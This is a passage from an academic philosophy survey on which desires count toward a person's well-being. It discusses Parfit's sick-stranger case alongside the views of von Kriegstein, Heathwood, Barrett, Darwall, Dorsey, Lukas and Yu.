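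He supports his theory with five versions of Parfit's story. In each, he meets a sick stranger and wants him to recover, and the stranger later does.

| What else happens | How much the recovery matters to his well-being |
|---|---|
| He never thinks of the stranger again | Not at all |
| He reads about the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased | Somewhat |
| He secretly gives some money towards the medical bills, but never learns of the recovery | Somewhat |
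| He starts a foundation to find a cure and gives it most of his time, but never learns of the recovery | More |
| He starts the foundation, learns of the recovery from its records and is elated | Very much |

The desire has the same object in all five versions, so the object cannot explain why the recovery matters more in some than in others. Von Kriegstein also sees no difference in kind between the version in which he forgets the stranger and the other four.

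Measuring relevance by degrees does not by itself exclude Parfit's desire. The adding theory already measures desires by their intensity, and Parfit's strong wish scores well above zero on that scale. The wish scores zero on von Kriegstein's account only because he replaces intensity with commitment and pleasure, so he needs to explain why these are the right things to measure.

His explanation is that they show how central something is to a person's identity as someone who can benefit or suffer harm. If a person is committed to bringing something about, it is one of that person's projects. If thinking about it is very pleasant, the person cares about it at a level below conscious judgement. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses a similar approach, on which it is good for people to realize goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify.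 He notes that it faces objections about self-sacrifice and about values unrelated to the person's own interests.

Satisfying even a strong and lasting hope can add nothing to a person's well-being. Von Kriegstein imagines wishing for peace in Ukraine without intending to do anything about it. When peace comes, he hears the news, soberly judges it a good thing and feels no happier. He concludes that it has not made him better off, however sincere his wish was. This fits the judgement that the stranger's cure does not benefit someone who hoped for it, even for years.

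On the simplest reading of von Kriegstein's theory, feeling pleased does not benefit someone if the belief behind the pleasure is false. In the case of the two letters, only the reader of the true letter would benefit, because what the misinformed reader is relieved about never happened. The deceived businessman would likewise get nothing from his happiness. Von Kriegstein is unsure whether this is too harsh, since it is reasonable to think that "at least he is happy". He suggests that part of what pleases the businessman may be the thought of his children loving him, which is a thought he really has. If so, his false pleasures benefit him somewhat, though less than true ones would.

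### Sacrifices and duties

Von Kriegstein thinks that Overvold went too far in excluding the father's desire that his sons attend college. On von Kriegstein's view, a father who has died for his sons is better off if the plan works and they flourish than if he has died for nothing, even if he would have been better off still by not making the sacrifice. For readers who doubt that anything can benefit the dead, von Kriegstein offers a case in which a father sends his children to a prosperous foster family, knowing that he will never see them again.

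As in Heathwood's reply to Overvold, the father's other losses can still make his death a genuine sacrifice. Von Kriegstein adds that we should discount the benefit of his sons' success because he can't be sure they will succeed. This seems out of place, because uncertainty affects how much the father can expect to gain when he decides, but gives no reason to reduce the benefit he actually gets if his sons succeed.

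It is harder to say how much a commitment made for moral reasons adds to well-being. Dorsey's two vaccinators, one pursuing her life's goal and the other making a moral sacrifice, may be equally committed, since both resolve to do the work and spend years on it. If one benefits more from the work, the difference must come from how much pleasure each takes in the results or from what each gives up. So a person who sacrifices a great deal to do her duty still gains something from doing it, though she may lose much more.

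### The well-wisher who dies too soon

Lukas tests the appeal to central ends by changing Parfit's story. After talking with the stranger, Parfit intensely wants to bring about the stranger's cure, and he offers some encouraging words to improve his chances. A few days later, while enrolling in medical school to learn how to help more, Parfit chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years afterwards, in a distant country, the stranger remembers the encouraging words. The memory lifts him out of a suicidal depression, and he takes his medicine and recovers. He would never have recovered without those words.

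Parfit seems to have achieved his aim, since he wanted to bring about the cure, acted to do so, and succeeded. But Lukas doesn't see why anyone who thought the cure irrelevant to Parfit in the original story should think it relevant now. In both stories Parfit never learns about the cure, and it has no effect on what he feels, thinks or does. Lukas concludes that either both cures benefit him or neither does.

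This argument is strong against someone who excludes the original desire because Parfit is unaware of the cure and unaffected by it. Someone who appeals to aims instead excludes it because Parfit was not trying to do anything about the stranger's illness, whereas in the new story he is. The difference is easier to see if his efforts are larger. Suppose he qualifies as a doctor, spends forty years developing the treatment, and dies a week before it saves the stranger. It is quite plausible that the treatment's success matters to how well his life went, just as it is plausible that the secret ruin of Judy's institution was bad for her.

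Two ways of measuring a person's investment also give different results in this example. Parfit is willing to change his whole career for the stranger, but he dies before he has given up more than a few days. Von Kriegstein counts resolve as well as action, so he may have to say that the cure benefits Parfit a good deal. Portmore would say that the cure benefits him only a little, because he has made little sacrifice for it to redeem. The smaller benefit seems more believable, and it may be hard to distinguish from no benefit at all.

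Lukas can explain the importance of central ends without excluding any desires. People usually want their central ends more intensely than other things, and pursuing an end gives them many further desires to satisfy. Suppose two people each want a disease cured with an intensity of 8. One does nothing about it, while the other starts a foundation and also wants to raise enough money, with an intensity of 6, and to recruit good researchers, with an intensity of 5. If all these desires are satisfied, the founder gains 19 points and the onlooker gains 8. Both Lukas and the philosophers who appeal to aims can therefore say that the founder gains more. They disagree about whether the onlooker gains 8 points or none.

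### A friend's illness and hopes about the past

People often care deeply about things they can't affect. Von Kriegstein considers someone who badly wants a friend to recover from an incurable disease but knows that nothing will help. The same person plans to buy a new pair of jeans next week. If we measure by commitment, buying the jeans counts for more than the friend's recovery, which can't be right.

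Von Kriegstein answers that the other scale corrects this result. The person believes that the friend is ill and takes deep displeasure in it, and this harm will greatly outweigh the benefit of the jeans. If the friend recovered against all the odds, the person's elation would be a great benefit.

One could instead widen the idea of commitment to include what people would do if they could. Von Kriegstein rejects this because it would count the same concern for the friend twice, once as unhappiness and once as a readiness to help. Another reason to reject it is that the stranger's cure would then benefit Parfit after all, since Parfit felt strong sympathy for the stranger and would presumably have pressed a button to cure him if he could.

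The appeal to displeasure may let in the stranger's cure too. Suppose you lose touch with your sick friend, who recovers, and you go on grieving because you believe the friend is still ill. Your grief is now a false displeasure, because the illness is over. If false displeasures harm people less than true ones, just as false pleasures benefit them less, then a recovery you never hear about makes you better off. Many people will accept this about a friend, but it would also apply to someone who still grieves over a stranger he met once on a train. Von Kriegstein does not say that false displeasures count for less, and he warns that extending his theory from well-being to its opposite isn't straightforward. But if false displeasures count in full, the friend's recovery does you no good until you learn of it.

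Hopes about the past pose an even harder problem for these views, because nobody can bring about what has already happened. Lukas thinks his life is better if his grandfather's sister wasn't murdered and his ancestors were honest. But these hopes can't be goals in Portmore's sense, and they involve no commitment in von Kriegstein's sense.

If Lukas learned that his ancestors were honest, he would feel relieved, and von Kriegstein could count that pleasure toward his well-being. If he never found out, his worry could make his life worse, but the worry would be the same whether or not they were honest. So on von Kriegstein's theory, their honesty makes no difference to how well his life goes as long as he believes nothing either way. Someone who agrees with Lukas about this case will think the theory excludes too much.

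Scanlon's astronomer suggests a partial answer. Suppose Lukas spent ten years writing a history that defended his ancestors' reputation. The accuracy of his book, and so the success of his project, would then depend on whether they were honest. But on this answer, their honesty would matter only to a descendant who had taken up such a project, while Lukas thinks it matters to anyone who cares enough about it.

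### Genuine attraction

All these views link well-being to what people try to do. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks that trying to get something can be a poor sign that getting it would benefit us. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work indoors, a man longs to go for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and the man goes to visit with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to visit in one sense, since he freely chose to, but in another sense he didn't want to at all.

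Heathwood uses "behavioural desire" for the sense in which people want to do whatever they voluntarily do. He contrasts this with genuine attraction, in which a person finds something appealing and feels at least some enthusiasm for it. On his theory, only genuine attractions count toward well-being. If you leave the last slice of pizza for a friend because you think you should, but long to eat it yourself, you satisfy your behavioural desire and frustrate the desire that counts. The theory therefore implies that you acted against your own interest, as most people would say. If you were delighted to see your friend enjoy it, leaving the slice might have been better for you too.

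Heathwood considers whether this excludes too much by imagining a being that plays chess to win but feels no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing. He argues that winning does it no good. Once we stop imagining a reserved person who secretly cares, he thinks, the being's victories seem to benefit it no more than they would a chess computer. On von Kriegstein's theory, by contrast, the being would seem to benefit from winning if it were firmly committed to it, though it may not be capable of such a commitment.

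The theories also disagree about the five test cases. In this table, the parent and the author have worked hard for what they want and care about it warmly, while the dutiful person acts without enthusiasm. None of the first four people ever learns what happened. "Yes" means only that the person gains something, though losses may outweigh the gain.

| Case | Achievement View | Commitment or pleasure | Genuine attraction |
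|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's cure, which a sympathetic man hopes for | No | No | Yes |
| The number of atoms, which excites a lover of primes | No | No | Yes |
| One's children flourishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An author's books being read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doing one's duty at great cost | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting only desires that involve genuine attraction gives the best result for the person who reluctantly does their duty, but it doesn't exclude the remote desires that caused the problem. Parfit's sympathy for the stranger is the kind of warm concern that Heathwood wants to count, and under Heathwood's distinction it counts even if Parfit can't help and never hears about the cure.

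Heathwood's restriction excludes some remote desires, because people often feel little about what is far away. He cites David Hume's observation that the same good can cause a violent passion when near and only a calm one when remote. In another of his examples, a museum visitor named Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees and would choose avoiding this over almost anything else, but she knows it can't happen and feels nothing about it. Heathwood concludes that satisfying her desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur does her no good.

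Many people want the inhabitants of the twenty-ninth century to flourish, in that they would choose it if offered the choice, but the thought hardly moves them. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying this desire brings them little or no benefit. If someone were moved to tears by the thought of those distant people living well, the desire would count in full. Heathwood does not present this distinction between kinds of desire as a solution to the problem of remote desires, and he notes that his own answer does not rely on it.

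## Wanting something for one's own sake

Parfit's concern for the sick stranger is warm enough to pass Heathwood's test of genuine attraction, but it is concern for someone else. Perhaps the cure fails to benefit Parfit because he wants it for the stranger's sake, not his own. Barrett defends this explanation. He suspects that many people who encounter the scope problem consider it but drop it because it looks like only the first step towards a solution. The target of a desire is the person for whose sake someone wants a thing, and the object is the thing wanted.

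### Two people who want the same thing

The best-known argument for looking beyond the objects of desires is Dorsey's example of two vaccinators. Both women want to vaccinate children in poor villages, but one sees the work as her life's goal and the other sees it as a moral sacrifice, and it seems to benefit only the first. If that is right, von Kriegstein points out, no rule that considers only the objects of desires can solve the scope problem. The Success Theory, for instance, has to treat the two women alike, because each wants something about her own life.

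Bykvist had described a way to resist this conclusion in 2002, ten years before Dorsey published the example. He holds that when people have an aim, what they want includes their own part in bringing the result about. He quotes Joel Feinberg, who observed that his interest in producing an excellent book is not fully satisfied if somebody else writes one. If so, perhaps only the first vaccinator's desire includes her own part in the work, and the objects of the desires could still explain why only she benefits.

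We could find out what the second woman wants by asking whether she would happily stay at home if a better nurse took her place. If she would, she wants to do the work only as a means to the children's health. Bykvist doubts that achieving an aim of this kind necessarily makes people better off, unless the underlying desire is in some way about themselves.

But she might insist on going. Suppose a travelling team once vaccinated her, and she believes she owes the same work to other children. Nobody else can fulfil this obligation for her, so she wants to do the work herself, just as the first woman does. She still dreads it, and it still seems to do her less good than it does the first woman. We could include her reason in the object and say she wants to vaccinate children in return for her own vaccination. Then the objects differ again, but only because we have made her reason for wanting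 the work part of what she wants.

Neither version shows that targets are what matters. The second woman dreads the work, and on Heathwood's theory that alone explains why it does not benefit her. Suppose instead that she loves every day of it but wants to do it entirely for the children's sake. Many people would say that she has a very good life. This may be because she enjoys the work, but it may also be because she gets to do what she wants, even though she doesn't want it for her own sake.

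### Self-interested grounds

L. W. Sumner wanted apartheid in South Africa to end, and it did, but he does not think its end made him better off. According to von Kriegstein, Sumner's explanation is that only desires held on self-interested grounds bear on well-being, and he wanted apartheid to end because it was unjust, which is a disinterested ground. A black South African might have wanted it to end both because it was unjust and because she wanted to live where she chose. Her second ground is self-interested, so the end of apartheid would benefit her.

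This proposal gives plausible results for the stranger's cure and for the dutiful person, whose grounds are moral. It is less clear how it should treat desires that have no grounds. A man who feels like lying in the sun may want to for no reason, self-interested or otherwise, yet doing so seems to be good for him.

Von Kriegstein argues that the proposal depends on an ambiguity. A "self-interested desire" can mean a desire for something for oneself, or a desire whose satisfaction benefits the person who has it. The proposal is trivial in the second sense, because it counts exactly the desires whose satisfaction benefits people. It is informative in the first sense, but von Kriegstein thinks it is false, because parents benefit when their children prosper even if they want this only for the children's sake. The same objection applies to Barrett's theory.

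### What someone who cared about you should want

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, starts from what it is to care about another person. People who care about someone want that person's good as an end, but someone who didn't care could also want it as an end. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys, and a desire for someone else's good might arise in the same way. Such a desire would lack concern for the person. Darwall therefore distinguishes the direct object of a caring desire, which is the person's good, from its indirect object, which is the person. If someone I care about is suffering, I am sad on her behalf, whereas a mere desire for her good would only leave me frustrated.

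Darwall uses care to define well-being:

Something is good for a person if and only if one should want it for that person's sake, insofar as one cares about the person.

The definition mentions what one *should* want because people who care about someone can be mistaken about what to want for them. It does not mention what that person wants. Darwall describes a depressed man who prefers to stay in bed. The man agrees that going out with friends would be better for him but asks why that matters, since he does not think he is worth caring about. He is wrong about this, but he isn't contradicting himself. Darwall concludes that people have reason to pursue their own good because they are worth caring about, and that the concept of well-being does not guarantee that they have this reason.

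The definition supports critics of the unrestricted theory in Parfit's case, since it implies that the stranger's recovery does not benefit him. A friend who cares about Parfit may hope that the stranger recovers, but it is hard to see why the friend should hope for this on Parfit's behalf. Similarly, someone who cared about the reluctant vaccinator would probably want her to stay at home.

A desire theorist can't simply adopt this definition, because something could be good for a person who doesn't want it and never will. Darwall accepts this. He thinks preference-based theories are attractive almost entirely because philosophers misunderstand what kind of reasons well-being provides. He argues that the best life for a person consists largely of activities in which they appreciate things of real worth, such as music or other people.

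The definition also seems to get the explanation backwards, since surely a friend should want Parfit to have something because it is good for him. Darwall considers this objection by comparing care with belief. We should believe what is true, but we can understand what truth is without mentioning what we should believe. Perhaps we can likewise understand what well-being is without mentioning what we should want for someone we care about.

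Darwall answers with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, though it has sold 12. Two friends know this and agree about every other fact, but one thinks the pleasant illusion is good for him and the other does not. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about whether to want the illusion for the novelist's sake. The example suggests that other kinds of facts don't settle what is good for someone. But the friends could be disagreeing about whether the illusion benefits the novelist, and disagreeing about what to want for him only as a result.

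### Believing that something is good for oneself

Dorsey's own theory makes well-being depend on the person's attitudes again. *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* describes two steps in his reasoning. First, what is good for a person depends on what she values, which may differ from what she desires. If an addict wants a drug but does not value taking it, Dorsey thinks that claiming the drug benefits her would alienate her from her own good. Second, he holds that to value something is to believe that it is good for oneself.

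Parfit hopes the stranger will recover, but he presumably doesn't believe the recovery would be good for himself, so it does not benefit him. Sumner likewise did not believe the end of apartheid was good for him. The first vaccinator probably thinks her work is good for her, while the second thinks hers is not.

Von Kriegstein tests the theory by adding the missing belief to Parfit's story, so that Parfit comes to believe the stranger's recovery would be good for Parfit himself. The recovery still does not seem to benefit him. Dorsey could try to exclude the belief as irrational, but it is hard to say what is irrational about it except that it is false, and its falsity is what the theory has to explain. Dorsey recognizes that his rationality requirement does not exclude such beliefs, and suggests that the theory may also need a restriction on objects.

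A belief of this kind can also come without any feeling. Von Kriegstein imagines learning of some event and judging, without pleasure, that his life has improved. He finds it implausible that the judgement itself could make the event good for him, though the judgement may be correct because the event may benefit him in some other way.

Making well-being depend on beliefs about well-being also excludes people who don't believe that anything is good for them. A newborn baby has no beliefs about well-being, and a welfare nihilist thinks that nothing is good for anyone, yet both can apparently benefit from warmth and company. People also often wonder what would be good for them. A woman deciding whether to move to the coast seems to be trying to find out whether the move would be good for her, but on Dorsey's theory, as long as she is rational, her conclusion would be true because she reached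 it.

### Barrett's four places

Barrett keeps the idea of wanting something for someone's sake but does without Darwall's "should" and Dorsey's belief. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation with three places, in which an agent wants an object with a certain strength. Barrett adds a fourth place for the target:

D(A, x, s, t)

An agent A can desire that x obtain, with strength s, for the sake of t. A and t are often the same person, but they need not be.

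Barrett's main example is a woman who is up for a prestigious award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. If the strength of his desire is 8, the accusation is that he has the first of these desires instead of the second:

D(father, his daughter wins, 8, father)

D(father, his daughter wins, 8, daughter)

The agent, the object and the strength of the desire are the same in both cases and only the target differs, so the first three can't explain her complaint. People can also want one thing for several people's sakes. Two partners who share the credit for a project may each want it to succeed partly for their own sake and partly for the other's. Some desires may have no target, such as a desire that there be beauty in the world.

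Barrett then restricts the desire theory as follows:

x is good for A to the extent that A intrinsically desires x for A's own sake.

Only desires of the form D(A, x, s, A), in which A wants x with strength s for A's own sake, count toward A's well-being. If a father's desire for his daughter to win an award has a strength of 5 for his own sake and 3 for hers, her winning it benefits him by 5.

One could object that the father wants the award only as a means, in one case to his own pleasure in having a successful child and in the other to his daughter's pleasure in her success. Barrett replies that this does not explain cases in which the desire is intrinsic. If a friend's child is in danger, you may want the child to be safe as an end in itself, and you may want this for the child's sake, for your friend's, or for nobody's in particular. These attitudes differ even though none of them treats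 the child's safety as a means.

Wanting something for its own sake can be confused with wanting it for a person's sake. The first means wanting it as an end, and the second means wanting it out of regard for that person. A single desire can be of both kinds.

Barrett thinks that a desire's target is psychologically basic, meaning that nothing simpler explains it. He compares it with a desire's strength, which many economists define by people's choices among gambles and many philosophers treat as basic. He considers defining targets by adapting Overvold's condition, so that a desire is for your sake if its object can obtain only while you exist. This fails because a prosecutor may want a witness to do his duty and testify, which the witness can do only while he exists, without wanting it for the witness's sake. Barrett adds that his solution does not require targets to be basic, since he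 could use a good definition if someone found one.

If targets are basic, however, two fathers could in principle differ only in whose sake they want the award for, and match in everything else they think, feel and do. It is hard to imagine what that difference would be. In practice, a father's emotions are a sign of whose sake he wanted it for. If the daughter loses, a father who wanted the award for her sake will be sad for her, while one who wanted it for his own will feel let down. Darwall used the same kind of emotional difference to distinguish care from a mere desire for someone's good. These signs make it easier to believe in targets, but they also suggest that a target may consist partly in dispositions to feel such emotions.

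### The five cases

With the targets that such desires usually have, Barrett's theory gives these results.

| Case | For whose sake does the person want it? | Does it benefit the person? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's cure | The stranger's | No |
| The number of atoms | Nobody's | No |
| One's children flourishing | The children's, and often also the parent's own | As far as it is for the parent's own sake |
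| An author's books being read | Mainly the author's own | Yes |
| Doing one's duty at great cost | Other people's, or nobody's | No |

None of the earlier restrictions does as well on all five. The theory also handles the dying man who gives a stranger his last dose of medicine, a hard case for the unrestricted theory. If he wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, the recovery adds nothing to the man's own well-being. He loses all the well-being his last month would have brought him, so his gift is a real sacrifice, however strongly he wanted to make it.

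Some hopes about the past can count too, although they cannot be aims. Lukas might hope, partly for his own sake, that his ancestors were honest, because he wants to come from a decent family. But when he hopes that his grandfather's sister escaped murder, he probably hopes so for her sake. Barrett's theory then implies that her survival would not benefit Lukas, though he would disagree.

The table lists the usual targets, but people can have others. Someone may want to do her duty for her own sake, because she wants to be an upright person. Barrett accepts that doing it would then benefit her, as success in any other personal project would. This is a reasonable result for a woman who takes pride in her integrity, but it brings back part of Overvold's problem, because if her desire were strong enough, even ruinous acts of duty would be good for her on balance.

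The theory does not settle whether the author benefits from readers he gains after his death. Barrett discusses a similar wish, that his friends visit his grave. He is inclined to think that people benefit only from desires they still have when those desires are satisfied, which would rule out a benefit in both cases, but he treats this as a separate question.

### The stranger again, for one's own sake

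We can test Barrett's theory by keeping Parfit's story and changing only the person for whose sake he wants the stranger to recover. Suppose he wants this for Parfit's own sake, and the stranger does recover. Barrett's theory then implies that Parfit is better off, which may seem as implausible as the result that led Parfit to reject the unrestricted theory.

Barrett first replies that the verdict is believable once we describe someone who could really have this desire. A person sometimes wants, for her own sake, someone else to be well. A parent may ask her grown child to "please wear a helmet for me," explaining that she isn't being paternalistic but selfishly wants him to be safe. To feel this about a stranger, Parfit would need to have found a kindred spirit on the train, someone who affected him deeply. Barrett thinks the stranger's recovery could then benefit Parfit as a spouse's recovery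 would.

This reply gives Parfit's desire a new target, but it also gives him a close bond. We can test which matters by keeping the bond and having him want the cure only for his friend's sake. It is at least as plausible that he benefits in this version, so the benefit Barrett attributes to the target may come from the bond instead.

In the other test, Parfit has the desire without any bond. Barrett is unsure what to think about this case, but he suggests that if satisfying the desire does Parfit no good, that is because the desire is bizarre and pointless, like the desire to count blades of grass. The case would then be part of the separate problem of worthless desires, and any solution to that problem would cover it.

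Grass-counting seems worthless because of its object, whereas Parfit's desire is for a sick man's recovery, which is plainly worth wanting. Only the target is odd, since he wants the recovery for his own sake. Bruckner's test would not obviously exclude this desire, because Parfit can explain what he sees in a cure. To exclude it, the test would also have to require him to explain why he wants the cure for his own sake. He could hardly do that without mentioning some benefit to himself, and on Barrett's theory there is no such benefit until he has the desire.

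### The charge of circularity

Barrett explains what is good for people in terms of what they want for their own sake. If we can't explain "for their own sake" without mentioning what is good for them, the theory is circular. Connie Rosati made a similar objection to Darwall in 2006, and Barrett answers two forms of it.

The simpler form of the objection is that wanting something for my own sake is the same as having a desire whose satisfaction is good for me. Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a fact about a person's psychology, and that a person can want something for your sake that isn't good for you. His example, something you don't want for your own sake, assumes his theory, but other examples don't. A father may want his son to spend his life in the village where the family has always lived, both as an end and for the son's sake, and be wrong that it would do the son any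 good. The simpler form of the objection therefore fails.

The subtler form concerns what people think. Perhaps to want something for someone's sake is to want it while thinking of it as good for them. Barrett's theory would then amount to this:

Something is good for a person if the person wants it, thinking of it as good for himself or herself.

Barrett denies that even this is circular, because the explanation mentions only a thought about well-being, not well-being itself. He compares it with the view that an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong, which has many faults but is not circular in a damaging way. The comparison is not very reassuring, because that view doesn't explain what people believe when they believe that an act is wrong. Similarly, this version of Barrett's theory would not explain what people think when they think that something is good for them, and neither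 does Dorsey's theory.

Barrett admits that some oddness remains, so he relies more on a second reply, that one can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would improve that person's well-being. A mother can tell her grown son that he is very well off but lives a life of villainy, and that for his sake she wants him to be good, even if it makes him worse off. Another parent might believe that a son who counts grass is perfectly well off, yet want him to live differently so that his life would have more meaning. Barrett also wants a friend's campaign for a local law to succeed, for the friend's sake, although the friend wants the law only for the sake of poorer neighbours.

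The example of the friend again depends on Barrett's theory, but the example of the two parents is convincing without it. It shows that "for his sake" does not just mean "for his well-being", so the subtler form of the objection also fails.

They also create a difficulty for the theory. If the mother can want her son to be good for his sake without thinking that it would benefit him, the son can want the same for himself. He might resolve to become a decent man for his own sake, convinced that it won't benefit him. Barrett's theory implies that he is mistaken, because whatever he intrinsically wants for his own sake is good for him to some extent, even if he loses more than he gains. Yet Barrett relies on people wanting things for another person's sake that do nothing for that person's well-being.

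Darwall's distinction between care and respect shows how this could happen. People can act for someone's sake out of care, which concerns the person's well-being, or out of respect, which concerns the person's dignity. A nurse may keep her promise to her patients for her own sake because she could not respect herself if she broke it. To exclude such desires, Barrett would have to count only what people want for their own sake out of care for themselves. He would then need to explain care without mentioning well-being, as Darwall tries to do by treating care as a natural psychological state that we can recognize without defining. This repair would make the charge of circularity harder to answer, though the charge does not refute Barrett's theory.

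### Parents who want nothing for themselves

Von Kriegstein's 2018 objection to Sumner also applies directly to Barrett's 2025 proposal. Some parents want their children to succeed for selfish reasons, such as living through them. Many others want it for the children's sake, and these parents seem to benefit at least as much when their children do well.

Suppose two mothers each want their sons' lives to go well with a strength of 10. The first wants this entirely for her son's sake, while the second wants it with a strength of 6 for her son's sake and 4 for her own. Barrett's theory implies that if both sons flourish, the first mother gains nothing from the satisfaction of this desire and the second gains 4. If both sons die, the first loses nothing from its frustration and the second loses 4. On this theory, if two such desires are equally strong, the one held more for the son's sake has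 less effect on the mother's well-being.

Barrett answers that close relationships give people both kinds of desire. People who love someone also come to want, for their own sake, that person's life to go well, so the first mother would be very unusual. This fits a good deal of ordinary experience. Parents ask their children to be careful for the parents' sake, and a mother who has lost her son may grieve both for him and for herself.

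Even an entirely unselfish mother has other desires, many of them for her own sake. She may want to see her son often and enjoy his company. Darwall suggests that raising children benefits parents largely because it lets them appreciate their children's worth. These benefits explain why children usually matter so much to how well their parents' lives go. They don't extend to Parfit's exile, who never learns that an avalanche has killed one of his children. If the death is bad for him even though it was only for the child's sake that he wanted the child to live, Barrett's theory leaves out a serious harm.

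Barrett could insist that the exile, like nearly every parent, must also have wanted the child to live for the exile's own sake. How he used to worry, or what he used to ask of his children, may be evidence for this. But if the only evidence is that the child's death seems bad for him, we are using a judgement about his well-being to decide what he wanted for his own sake, when the theory was supposed to use what he wanted for his own sake to decide what affects his well-being.

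## Counting every desire, or giving up the theory

Barrett's theory leaves out the death of the exile's child, and each of the other restrictions leaves out something that seems to matter or counts something that doesn't. One response is to stop looking for a restriction and accept that the stranger's cure benefits Parfit. Another is to stop basing well-being on desires.

### A benefit too small to notice

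Lukas thinks that restricted desire theories either fail to exclude the desires that seem irrelevant or lose the breadth that made the desire theory attractive. He therefore accepts that the cure is good for Parfit and tries to explain why people believe otherwise.

Lukas starts his explanation from the number of desires people have, which he suggests may reach millions or even billions in a lifetime, many of them intense. Some last only as long as an itch, while others concern a whole life, such as the desire for more pleasure than pain over its course. He pictures them as a sphere with a dense core of desires about a person's own sensations and immediate surroundings. Desires about family, friends and work lie further out, followed by desires about strangers, with those about the number of atoms near the edge. Parfit's concern for the stranger is a single desire far from the core.

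Suppose a man has a million desires with an average intensity of 5, of which 600,000 are satisfied and 400,000 are frustrated. His lifetime total is 5 × 600,000 − 5 × 400,000 = 1,000,000. He also wants a stranger to recover, with an intensity of 6. His total is 1,000,006 if the stranger recovers and 999,994 if the stranger dies. The stranger's fate changes the value of the man's life by about 0.001 per cent.

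Lukas thinks we misjudge such a case because we notice that the stranger's cure would not bring us anything we care about more, such as a loving family or even relief from an itchy ear. We then conclude that the cure would make no difference to us, when we should infer only that the difference is negligible. The difference is more than zero because Parfit does care, at least a little, whether the stranger lives.

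People may also go wrong by thinking about the wrong part of a life. Lukas discusses Richard Brandt's example of a religious sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but asks for one when he is dying. On Lukas's theory, a priest would make the man's last moments better, even if his earlier desire was strong enough for the visit to make his life as a whole worse. When we ask what is good for someone, we usually have the present and future in mind. If Parfit has forgotten the stranger by the time of the cure, the cure does nothing for his well-being at that time, and people may notice only this.

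The small size of the benefit can't be the whole explanation, because people recognize other tiny benefits, such as relief from an itch. Lukas could reply that relief is something we feel. A fairer comparison is a retired teacher who mildly wants her former pupils to remember her fondly and never finds out that they do. If people think that she gains slightly but that Parfit gains nothing from a cure he wanted more strongly, the weakness of his desire does not explain their judgement.

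### People who care most about strangers

Lukas's explanation depends on remote desires being few and fairly weak. Yu (2022) tests it in *Hidden Desires* by imagining that Parfit likes meeting strangers and forms a strong desire about the life of each one. He never sees any of them again, and all these desires are satisfied. If he has 10,000 such desires, each with an intensity of 8, they add 80,000 points to his total, as much as 16,000 satisfied desires of average strength about his own life. Yu thinks Parfit still does not seem to benefit much.

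The result is stranger still for someone who cares more about distant generations than about herself. Suppose Tove is lying alone in a dark room with a migraine. She wants the pain to stop with an intensity of 9, company with an intensity of 6, and people in the twenty-ninth century to flourish with an intensity of 20. If they will flourish, these three desires give her afternoon a value of 20 − 9 − 6 = +5. If they won't, its value is −20 − 9 − 6 = −35. Her background desires, such as to go on breathing, add the same amount either way. The theory therefore implies that events eight centuries away change the value of her afternoon by 40 points, while the migraine lowers it by 9.

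Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, points out that a perfectly moral and altruistic life could be "pure hell" for the person who lives it. He imagines a life that is filled with terrible headaches, lacks any worthwhile achievement, and ends in an early and agonizing death. If Tove lived such a life and the twenty-ninth century went as she hoped, her life could count as good for her under the unrestricted theory.

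Lukas could answer that Tove is very unusual, since almost everyone is mostly concerned with themselves. He similarly thinks the case of the man who no longer wants to retire to Florida is too improbable to count against the theory. But some people do devote themselves to others they will never meet, and Tove's concern is much easier to understand than a wish about Napoleon's favourite colour.

A defender might insist that what matters most to Tove should make the most difference to her well-being. Peter Railton's principle that a person's good must appeal to her doesn't support this. The principle implies that nothing is good for Tove unless she could find it attractive, but the unrestricted theory needs the further claim that everything she finds attractive is good for her.

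### Hidden desires

Yu agrees with Lukas that the cure benefits Parfit but thinks the case needs a better explanation. Thought experiments mention only a few of a person's desires, and readers supply the rest from what they would want in the same position. Yu calls a desire hidden if it is realistic to attribute it to the person but easy to overlook because it isn't mentioned.

Yu also uses hidden desires to answer another objection. In an example from Dale Dorsey, a pilot named Faith has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests and become one, or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. If each desire has an intensity of 5, the theory seems to imply that both options are equally good for her. But most people think she has more reason to take the tests. Yu replies that Faith probably also wants to keep the ambitions that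 make her who she is. If this desire has an intensity of 3, taking the tests is worth 5 + 3 = 8 to her and taking the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2.

The pill might also give her a new desire, with an intensity of 3, to be rid of her old ambition. Taking the pill would then be worth 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If the new desire had an intensity of 6, the options would be equally good for her, and Yu accepts this result. These variations change only the description of Faith, not the theory.

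In the stranger's case, the hidden desire is to know whether the stranger has recovered, and it is frustrated because Parfit never finds out. If his desire for the stranger's recovery has an intensity of 5 and his desire to know about it has an intensity of 3, he gains 2 on balance. He would have gained 8 if he had heard the news. Yu thinks people mistake this reduced benefit for no benefit, as they do with the wish about the number of atoms.

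Yu has reasons independent of the stranger's case for attributing this desire to Parfit. Someone who wants her mother to be happy usually wants to know whether she is, and feels anxious when she can't find out. Jennifer Hawkins, whom Yu quotes, argues that caring about something includes wanting to know how things stand with it. People often want to know even when they expect bad news, so expecting to enjoy the news is not their only reason for wanting to know.

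One objection is that Parfit's desire to know the stranger's fate seems to be frustrated as soon as they part, long before the cure, so its frustration would not coincide with the benefit and hide it. Yu replies that people want to know how something will turn out only on condition that there is a fact to know, so Parfit's desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated until the stranger's fate is settled. This reply assumes that there are not yet facts about the future, which many philosophers dispute. Yu adds that even if the frustration comes earlier, Parfit gains only 5 from the cure when it happens, while someone who hears the news gains 8, and people may mistake the smaller benefit for none.

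### Whether hidden desires predict the judgements

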